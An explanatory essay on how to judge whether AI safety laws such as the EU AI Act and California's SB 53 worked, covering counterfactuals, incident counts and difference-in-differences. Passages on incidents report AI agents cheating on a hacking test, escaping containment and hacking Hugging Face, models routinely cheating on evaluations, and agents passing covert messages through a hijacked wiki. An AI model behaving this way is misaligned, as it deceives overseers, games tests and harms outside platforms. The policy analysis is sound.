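# How to tell whether an AI safety regulation worked

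## What it would mean for an AI rule to have worked

Regulation of the most capable AI systems is recent. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. California enacted the first American statute aimed at such systems in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed within ten months. These laws mainly cover frontier models, which are general-purpose systems of the kind behind chatbots and software agents. Only a few companies can afford to train them. Legislators fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into critical computer systems or escape its operators' control.

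Whether a rule has reduced those dangers is a question about cause and effect. Economists, statisticians and public-health researchers have studied the same question about other laws for decades, in work called policy evaluation. An evaluation compares what happened under a rule with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Most of the difficulty and most of the disputes concern that estimate.

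### The rules now in place

Current AI rules mainly attach duties to models above a certain size, make companies disclose information, or restrict who may use a model.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions. The company must then notify the European Commission, though it may argue that its model does not deserve the label. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's power to fine companies that breach them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that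 the Commission can also apply the label to smaller models. It found that the EU rules cover more models than any American state law and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) also has a threshold, ten times higher at 10^26 FLOP, but it mainly requires disclosure. The statute, which the public archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model above the threshold or started to. Such a company must publish a transparency report with each new model, tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a "frontier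 AI framework", a document that sets out how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies.

SB 53 became operative on 1 January 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*). New York's RAISE Act, in its final form (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. So does the Illinois act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

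| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

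In early December 2026, then, California's is the only one of the three state laws that companies have actually had to obey.

The restriction on use lasted 18 days. On 12 June 2026 the US federal government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order. Anthropic could not check its users'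 nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Because an order written for foreign nationals ended up cutting off all users, anyone evaluating it has to decide whether to study the order as written or as carried out.

### From the rule to the harm

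These rules can reduce harm only indirectly. A company has to comply, and compliance has to change what it does, such as by making it test more or release later. Those changes have to make its systems safer, and the safer systems have to do less damage in the world. Any step can fail even if the previous one succeeded, so a claim that a rule "worked" may refer to compliance, conduct, the systems or the harm.

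A company could comply with SB 53 without changing its conduct. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a company that posted the same document in 2026 as in 2025 would comply fully. The legislature also found that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient, which left some room for improvement. Companies can also drop voluntary practices when competition tightens, so a law that keeps them in place has an effect even if no change is visible.

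Even when developers comply fully, the state may not learn about the kind of event that worries it. In 2026 agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state judged the episode to be below SB 53's reporting threshold. A break-in that hurts nobody can fall outside the statute's definition of an incident, which requires death or bodily injury, a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or a model that has deceived its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

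A regulation may change what companies do without making their systems less dangerous. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its mitigations and follow its own framework, so *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, slightly overstates its objection that the law does not oblige a company to mitigate the risks it finds. But the developer chooses the mitigations, and no rule sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). A developer could test more thoroughly, document the results carefully and release the same model.

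The June directive shows how the last step can fail. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the main model. By the company's account, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. This made one model safer in one respect, but Anthropic also found in tests that several weaker models, some made by other companies, could identify the same software flaws. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 lost very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. On the day the controls ended, it was still unclear what the company had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

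Even when every step succeeds, the effect usually shrinks from one step to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that four of five companies already run a certain safety test, and a law makes the fifth run it too. If the test prevents 20% of the serious incidents that a company's models would otherwise cause, and the fifth company's models account for a tenth of all incidents, the law prevents 2% of incidents (0.2 × 0.1). Compliance rises from 80% to 100%, but a researcher who counts incidents has to detect a 2% change in a figure that may vary by far more than that from year to year.

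### The effect of a rule, defined

Let Y be an outcome, say the number of serious incidents in a year that involve one company's models. Two values of Y are possible for that company in that year: Y(1) if the rule applies to it, and Y(0) if the rule does not. The causal effect of the rule is the difference between them:

Y(1) − Y(0)

Researchers call a company, state or model to which a rule applies a treated unit. Its outcome under the rule, Y(1), happens, and evaluators can in principle measure it. Its outcome without the rule, Y(0), is the counterfactual and never happens. For a unit outside the rule, Y(0) happens and Y(1) is the counterfactual. Statisticians call the inability to observe both outcomes for the same unit the fundamental problem of causal inference. More data cannot solve it, because no one could learn from records how OpenAI would have behaved in 2026 without SB 53. Every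 evaluation method therefore estimates the missing outcome from the same unit at another time, from other units at the same time, or from both.

Using the notation also requires specifying what "without the rule" means, which public argument tends to skip. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the Hugging Face hack, Pho reports, Wiener said the governor should have gone with SB 1047. Wiener was comparing SB 53 with the stricter bill, so he can be right even if people who defend SB 53 as better than no law are right too.

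The treated unit's own past, the most tempting stand-in for Y(0), does not show what would have happened later without the law. Suppose a law takes effect on 1 January. In the year before, people gave AI agents 10 million tasks and 40 of them ended in serious incidents, a rate of 4 per million. In the year after, use doubles to 20 million tasks and there are 60 incidents. An opponent of the law can say that incidents rose by half, and a supporter can reply that the rate fell from 4 per million to 3. Both statements are correct, but neither estimates the law's effect, which depends on what the second year's rate would have been without it.

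| What would have happened without the law | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate stays at 4 per million | 80 | 60 | 20 fewer incidents |
| More capable agents take on riskier work, and the rate rises to 5 | 100 | 60 | 40 fewer |
| Companies improve their safeguards anyway, and the rate falls to 3 | 60 | 60 | None |
| Safeguards improve faster still, and the rate falls to 2 | 40 | 60 | 20 more |

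The observed figures are identical in every row. A little algebra locates the trouble. The before-and-after change is 60 − 40, which can be split in two:

60 − 40 = [60 − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − 40]

The first bracket is the effect of the law. The second is the change that would have happened without it, and the plain comparison is right only if this second bracket is zero. In this example, the underlying rate would have to fall by exactly half while use doubles, as in the last row. There is no reason to expect that when capabilities and use are both growing fast.

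It would be easy to make this mistake about California's first year under SB 53. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the governor's office in November, referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. There might have been as many incidents, or more, without SB 53, because the models of 2026 were far better at finding such weaknesses than those of 2025. A before-and-after comparison would still count all of the incidents against the law.

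### Why there is no trial, and where to look instead

Random assignment provides the best substitute for observing what would have happened without the rule. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide which units come under a rule, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their outcomes estimates the rule's average effect. This is why medicine relies on randomised trials.

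A legislature can hardly choose at random which companies must obey a national law, and a trial with only five to eight companies would be very small. Randomising by state would not help much either, because frontier developers sell the same model everywhere, so residents of a state without the law would still use a model the law had shaped. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three state laws together already amount to a de facto national standard. Officials can randomise smaller things, such as the order in which they inspect companies. To evaluate the whole law, researchers must rely on quasi-experiments, which estimate the effect of a change that was not randomly assigned.

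The longest relevant experience with such studies comes from American firearm and drug policy. There are only fifty states, and in any decade only some of them change a given law. These changes are not random, because legislators tend to act after a shooting or during a wave of overdoses, and the states that act differ in politics and population from those that do not. AI laws are no less political. The governor's office presented its November proposals as an answer to federal failure, while a federal task force exists to challenge state AI laws in court. The harms are also statistically rare. A small state may record so few firearm deaths among children that its yearly count changes sharply without any change in the law, and the catastrophes SB 53 defines should be far rarer.

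Laws of the same type can also differ in what they require. Two states may both have a database of opioid prescriptions, but only one may require doctors to check it. A study that treats the two states alike can miss the effect of that requirement. A study that codes California, New York and Illinois alike as "has a frontier AI law" can make the same mistake, because one of them requires audits and the reporting deadlines range from three days to fifteen.

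The precedents help more with method than with data. Firearms researchers can use death certificates to count deaths in each state over decades. No comparable register exists for harms from AI, and the oldest of the state laws has been in effect for less than a year.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide before studies of this kind exist. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that acting early may lock in policies that do not work, while acting late may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because it requires companies to produce evidence about risk that later laws can draw on.

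SB 53 supplies more evidence about the risks of AI than about the effects of the law itself. Mandatory incident reports began with the law, so no matching count exists for the years before it. The reports are exempt from California's public-records act, and the state will release only anonymised totals, in annual reports that begin in January 2027. New York's equivalent starts a year later. Legislators can learn from these totals which dangers are growing, but the totals offer little help in estimating Y(0), the outcome without the rule.

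Waiting to adopt a rule does not solve the problem, because nobody can observe Y(1), the outcome under the rule, until some government adopts it. Adopting the rule everywhere at once also makes its effect harder to measure, since it leaves no unregulated place for comparison. We can learn the most when some places or companies come under a rule earlier than others.

On 18 November 2026, six weeks before its first annual incident report could appear, California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, compulsory independent testing, power to order an emergency shutdown and limits on AI systems that design their own successors. None of these recommendations is law yet. If the legislature takes them up in 2027, it will probably vote before anyone has a credible estimate of what SB 53 changed.

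## Choosing the outcome and measuring it

Before estimating an effect, an evaluator has to choose an outcome, the quantity whose change will count as the effect. It can come from any point in the chain from compliance to harm. The easiest outcomes to measure are which documents companies publish and how much information they contain. Test results for the models take more work to obtain and interpret, and incident counts depend on who is looking for incidents. Legislators care most about catastrophes, but most years would have none, with or without a law.

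### Compliance

Even compliance can be hard to measure. In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and gender bias. They must also publish the audit and post a notice telling applicants about the software.

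In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents that autumn as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

A missing notice is not necessarily a violation, so rates of 5% and 3% do not prove mass disobedience. The law applies only if the software dominates the hiring decision, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and an outsider cannot tell whether it does. The study lists seven possible reasons for a missing document. For example, the employer may use no such tool, may have decided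 that its tool falls outside the law, or may send the notice by email. It may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private, which would be a violation. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the research team, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it used hiring algorithms elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, in order to comply. The law had changed that company's conduct, but a count of published audits would not distinguish it from a company that ignored the law.

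The audits that employers published are a poor guide to the rest. Auditors report an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios fell below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An average of the published ratios would therefore partly reflect which employers were willing to publish.

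The city's own enforcement figures are no better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the agency that enforces the law. The agency had identified one possible violation among 32 companies, and the comptroller's staff found 17 more that it had missed at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If it does, recorded violations should rise even if employers behave exactly as before.

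SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it covers so few companies that a researcher can check each one's website for the required framework. But the law provides no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Pho's article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Null compliance is also a problem with incident reports, because a company that files none may have had no incident, may have failed to notice one, or may have decided that what it noticed fell below the threshold.

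### Disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure how much AI companies disclose. A team of mainly university researchers has published it since 2023. The index scores each company on 100 indicators, such as whether the company reveals how much computation it used to train its main model. The latest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025).

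| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers searched public sources | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; the researchers gathered the rest | 41 |

Transparency scores rose by half and then fell most of the way back, but the researchers changed how they measured transparency each time, so the scores don't show a simple trend. In 2024 they began asking companies for reports, and companies responded by releasing new information on 16.6 indicators on average. This made more information public, but only because the researchers had asked for it. In 2025 they added new indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's page on *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several others harder to meet. They also scored four companies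 for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last with 14 points each.

Following the same companies over time removes the effect of new entrants. OpenAI's score fell 14 points between 2024 and 2025, Meta's 29 and Mistral's 37, but those drops reflect changes in the indicators as well as in the companies' conduct. Comparing a single item separates the two better. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a real decline in disclosure. Evaluating a disclosure law would require many such comparisons, with the same companies and scoring rules throughout.

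The researchers finished the 2025 scores before SB 53 took effect, so the scores can serve only as a baseline for that law. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that did not. This is weak evidence that the code made companies more open, because a company that is already open has less to lose by signing.

Even an accurate measure of disclosure would not show whether the disclosures have much to do with danger. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), from Stanford Law School, objects that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". One way to check is to compare companies' warnings with what later goes wrong. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) did this for 1,901 AI incidents, using the risk warnings that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange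 Commission. When the study sorted risks into seven broad domains, 42% of the incidents had no matching warning. When it counted a warning about any AI harm as a match, 26% still had none. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies write those filings for investors, and safety frameworks may do better, but that would need to be tested.

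### Test results and other proxies

Documents and transparency scores are proxy outcomes, which are measurable substitutes for the harm a rule is meant to prevent. A model's behaviour in safety tests is a closer proxy. A researcher can give the same dangerous requests to models released before and after a law and count how often each one helps. Thousands of these tests cost little to run, and they can be done before any harm occurs.

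A proxy is valid for an evaluation if the rule's effect on the proxy reliably predicts its effect on the harm. A proxy that is correlated with the harm may not meet this condition. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but a randomised trial then found that two of the drugs increased the death rate compared with a placebo.

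The logic fits in one line. Write ΔS for the rule's effect on the proxy and ΔH for its effect on the harm:

ΔH = b × ΔS + d

Here b is how much the harm changes when the proxy changes by one unit, and d is the rule's effect on the harm through other routes. Someone who relies on a proxy assumes that b reflects cause and effect, that the rule doesn't change b, and that d is close to zero. The heart drugs had a large, harmful d. A testing mandate could have one too, if a company met it by moving engineers from security work to paperwork.

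The assumption about b tends to fail once companies aim at the proxy. *Null Compliance* traces this idea to the psychologist Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that a measurement becomes less reliable the more people use it to make decisions. Suppose a model helps with 10% of dangerous requests, both in a published test and in real use. Its developer then trains it to refuse the published requests, and the rate drops to 1% on the test but only to 9% on unpublished requests. An evaluator who assumed the old relationship still held would report a 90% improvement, when the true one is 10%.

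Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model was trained on the tests used to evaluate it. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports. Evaluators can guard against this by writing new tests after the model is finished and keeping them secret, but old and new results are then comparable only if the tests are equally difficult.

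Models can also corrupt a test without help from their developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The Hugging Face break-in began with cheating on a test of hacking skill that OpenAI had set its agents. Around 700 of them joined an attack on the company that held the answers. If the attack had gone unnoticed, their score would have been useless as a measure of how well they could solve the test problems.

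### Reported incidents

Incident reports concern real events, which makes them attractive, but a law that requires reporting changes the measure along with the thing measured. If N incidents occur and companies report a share p of them, the number of reports is

R = p × N

Suppose a law cuts true incidents from 100 a year to 80, and its reporting mandate raises the share that are reported from 20% to 60%. Reports would then rise from 20 (0.2 × 100) to 48 (0.6 × 80), more than doubling even though incidents fell by a fifth. Reports would fall only if the reported share stayed below 25%, and a mandate that raised it so little would have failed.

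The chance that an incident is found and disclosed can change quickly, as it did in 2026. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, other developers found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and then reported that break-ins had already occurred at three organisations (Faegre Drinker, *AI briefing*). A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden rise that summer, partly because developers were searching more.

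Sometimes outsiders find the problem instead of the company. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Even when the law requires companies to report incidents, they cannot report what they have not noticed. States that restrict AI-generated campaign material have the same problem because they can count only the fakes that somebody recognises.

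The legal definition of an incident matters as much as detection. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, under which the Hugging Face attack could qualify only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena explain that the deception must materially raise catastrophic risk, serve to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. They thought the last two conditions arguable and the first hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. SB 53 did not cover the wiki episode either.

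European regulators received notice of both. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required it to. But Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to an exemption for testing before a model reaches the market. The Act excludes real-world testing from this exemption, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unsettled how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly sealed test.

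The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki episode, without saying under which provision. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the episode met the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. He suggests that OpenAI may have filed anyway because the EU code of practice states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and because the company had just said publicly that its disclosure practices needed to expand. If he is right, the European count of incident reports partly reflects how much a company has to gain by looking cooperative.

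Comparing the two registers would therefore show incidents in Europe and none in California, although the company and the events were the same. A change in definition can distort comparisons over time in the same way. In November 2026, the Governor of California published recommendations that include wider incident reporting. If the legislature agrees, California's count will probably jump in the first year of the new definition, and anyone comparing the years before and after the change will need to recount the older events under the new rule.

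A rule can also make its target harder to measure. After the United States restricted chip exports to Chinese supercomputing centres, Chinese operators largely stopped submitting their fastest new machines to the TOP500, the public ranking of supercomputers, so the list began to understate China's computing power. Safety reporting rules can have the same effect if companies must report the problems they find but don't have to look for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires companies to report on their risk assessments but sets no minimum standards for those assessments, companies have a reason to assess less thoroughly.

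Independent databases offer a partial check because they do not depend on any one law and they cover the period before it. The AI Incident Database, which compiles public reports, lists the Hugging Face attack as incident 1604, with 12 reports. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also classifies it as an incident (OECD, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026). However, the chance that these databases record an incident depends on what journalists cover. The number of reports about an event reflects the attention it received, and attention to AI failures grew enormously in 2026.

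An evaluator with two lists of incidents can estimate the total number, including incidents missing from both lists. Suppose the state receives 48 reports and outside researchers independently find 20 incidents, 12 of which also appear in the state's reports. The state has caught 12 of the researchers' 20, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the true total is 48 / 0.6 = 80. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Spectacular incidents tend to appear on both, which makes the lists look more complete than they are and the estimate too low.

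An American death certificate may record that someone died of an overdose without naming the drug, and the share of such certificates varies between states and over time. If 1,000 people die of opioid overdoses in each of two years, but the share of certificates that name the opioid rises from 75% to 90%, recorded opioid deaths rise from 750 to 900. If a state passes an opioid law while improving its coroners' work, the law can therefore look harmful. Overdose researchers respond by also counting deaths from all drugs, or by estimating the missing drug from other details on the certificate. Both methods rely on the death itself being recorded, which it almost always is, but there is no equivalent record of an AI incident that nobody notices.

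### The arithmetic of rare harm

Perfect reporting would still leave the problem of small numbers. If serious incidents happen independently and at a steady average of λ a year, the probability of seeing exactly k of them in a year follows the Poisson formula:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If incidents average 4 a year, the chance of having none in a given year is 1.8%, of having one is 7.3%, and of having two is 14.7%, which adds up to about 24%. So even if a law has no effect, there is nearly a one in four chance that its first year will have two incidents or fewer, and its supporters could then say that incidents have halved.

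A stricter standard of proof guards against this, but it makes it easier to miss a law that works. Researchers conventionally want a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. If the law had no effect, the probability of one incident or fewer would be 9.2%, so only a year with none would pass. If the law halved the rate of serious incidents to 2 a year, the chance of a year with none would be 13.5%, and an evaluator using the conventional standard would miss the effect about six times in seven.

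Counting incidents over more years makes an effect easier to detect. Over five years, we would expect 20 incidents if the law had no effect and 10 if it halved the rate. The probability of seeing 12 or fewer is about 4% in the first case and 79% in the second, so the test is reasonably good. But this assumes that, apart from the law's effect, the underlying rate stayed at 4 a year for all five years. That is very unlikely for AI, because the models of 2026 can do things that those of 2021 could not, and far more people use them. Incidents that arrive in clusters, as when one flaw affects several companies, make the calculation even less reliable.

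For catastrophes the numbers are bleaker. If none occurs in five years, the highest yearly rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the λ that solves

e^(−5λ) = 0.05

which gives λ ≈ 0.6. Five quiet years therefore cannot exclude an underlying rate of one catastrophe every 20 months. Pushing the limit down to one a century would take about 300 quiet years. Nor can the quiet years say much for a law. If SB 53 cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, five years without one would be 95% likely with the law and 90% likely without it.

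No evaluation in the next decade is likely to show directly that an AI rule has made catastrophe less probable. Evaluators will have to measure more frequent events, such as near misses and failed tests, and give evidence that these events predict catastrophe. They could show, for instance, that past accidents followed from the kinds of failure the tests detect.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

Gun researchers can count only the deaths a law targets or count all deaths. Suppose a law that makes handguns harder to buy prevents 20 gun suicides a year in one state, but 8 of those 20 people die by another method. Total suicides fall by 12, so a study that looks only at gun deaths overstates the lives saved by two thirds.

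Total suicides are the outcome that matters, but the law's effect is harder to detect in them. Yearly counts of this size usually vary by chance by roughly their square root, which is 10 for gun suicides and about 13 for all suicides. Gun suicides fell by twice their usual chance variation, and total suicides fell by slightly less than theirs. Researchers therefore need gun suicides to detect whether the law had any effect and total suicides to learn whether it saved lives.

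AI rules can lead to the same kind of switching. Employers who drop a hiring algorithm to avoid Local Law 144 go back to human reviewers, and no law requires them to disclose how biased those reviewers are. The measure equivalent to total suicides would be hiring discrimination by any method. Frontier laws may shift misuse to models they don't cover. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads from one computer to the next. An evaluation of SB 53 that counted only incidents at large developers would miss such an attack, while one that counted every AI-assisted attack would also include many that the law could never have affected.

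### Whether costs belong in the verdict

The outcomes discussed so far are all harms, and a rule can reduce harm just by reducing use. If AI agents cause 3 serious incidents per million tasks, a rule that cuts the number of tasks from 20 million to 10 million cuts incidents from 60 to 30 without making any system safer. Whether that counts as success depends on what the lost tasks were worth. The number of incidents is the better measure of harm to the public, but the rate per task, which stays at 3 per million, better shows whether the systems became safer.

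Much of the political argument about AI laws concerns this trade-off between safety and innovation. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of approval before release, because that "leaves space for experimentation". By that standard, part of a law's merit is what it does not prevent. Nick Maduros, who heads California's Government Operations Agency, denies that there is a trade-off and calls safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin". He may be right about some rules, since customers may buy more from companies they trust, but his claim about effects needs the same evidence as any other.

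People who want to leave costs out have a reasonable case. Weighing costs against benefits requires putting a monetary value on a small change in the chance of mass death, and two evaluators who agree on every measurement can reach opposite verdicts by choosing different values. Costs also tend to appear first. Companies can attribute compliance spending to the law within months and have every reason to report it, while a prevented catastrophe is never recorded. An early verdict that included costs would therefore be biased against almost any safety rule, although evaluators can also miss some costs, such as products that nobody built because of the law.

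Leaving costs out is worse, because a total ban would then count as the best possible rule. It is more defensible to estimate the effects on harm and cost separately, each against what would have happened without the rule, and to let elected politicians decide how much cost a given reduction in harm justifies. They could commit to an answer before a law takes effect, which would make it hard to adjust once the results are in. Writing about the defeat of SB 1047, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) asked opponents of regulation to state how severe, likely and imminent they expected the harms to be, and asked supporters how far they were prepared to burden or curtail AI development.

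## Comparing regulated and unregulated places before and after a law

After choosing an outcome, evaluators have to estimate what it would have been without the law. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group (states without the law) from the change in the treated group (states with it). The method combines two comparisons that are inadequate on their own. A before-and-after comparison is not enough, and neither is comparing states with and without the law in a single year, because the states may have differed before any of them legislated.

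Suppose some states pass laws on AI-generated election material, and a researcher measures what share of campaign content is made with AI.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with a law | 8% | 12% | +4 points |
| States without one | 7% | 13% | +6 points |

Estimate = (12 − 8) − (13 − 7) = −2 percentage points

AI content rose from 8% to 12% in the regulated states, 2 points less than it rose elsewhere. The method assumes that without the laws, the regulated states would have had the same 6-point rise as the other states and reached 14%. Fixed differences between the groups don't affect the estimate. The regulated states started a point higher, but the estimate would be the same if they had started ten points higher and risen by the same 4 points.

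The calculation relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. If they would not have, the estimate contains an error, δ:

Estimate = effect of the law + δ

Here δ is the change in AI content that would have occurred in the regulated states without the law, minus the change in the other states. The researcher observes only the sum of δ and the law's effect, which is −2 points. If δ is zero, the law cut AI content by 2 points. If δ is −2, the law had no effect, and if δ is −5, it raised AI content by 3 points.

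Difference-in-differences also assumes that nobody reacts before the law starts. If campaigns in the regulated states began cutting back while the legislature was still debating, the "before" figure includes part of the law's effect. If that figure would have been 9% rather than 8% without the early cuts, it would have risen to 15% without the law. The law's true effect is then −3 points, and the method understates it.

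The estimated effect of a law can also depend on whether researchers measure change in percentage points or proportionally. Suppose AI content goes from 8% to 13% in regulated states and from 4% to 8% elsewhere. The share rose by one percentage point more in the regulated states, so the law seems to have increased AI content. But the share doubled elsewhere, and doubling would have taken the regulated states to 16%, so in proportional terms the law seems to have cut it by 3 points. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) points out that trends parallel in absolute terms are generally not parallel in proportional terms, and vice versa. This is a serious problem for anything that spreads as fast as AI, and researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

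### What earlier trends can reveal

Nobody can observe δ after the law has passed, but researchers can check whether the two groups were moving together beforehand. Here are two possible histories for the same states:

| | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States without a law | 1% | 7% | 13% |
| States with a law, history A | 2% | 8% | 12% |
| States with a law, history B | 4% | 8% | 12% |

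In history A, both groups rose by 6 points before the law, and the regulated states slowed only afterwards, which supports the estimate of −2. In history B, the regulated states were already rising by 4 points a year while the others rose by 6. That gap in growth was also −2, so the law may have changed nothing. The final two columns, which produce the estimate, are identical in both histories.

Passing this check does not prove that the trends would have stayed parallel without the law. In a well-known example repeated by Roth and colleagues, the average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge, but bar mitzvahs, which Jewish boys celebrate at 13, do not make boys taller. Similarly, hardly any campaigns used generative AI before 2023, so the share of AI content was close to zero in every state. These flat trends are parallel, but they provide very little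 evidence of how quickly each state's candidates would have taken up the new tools.

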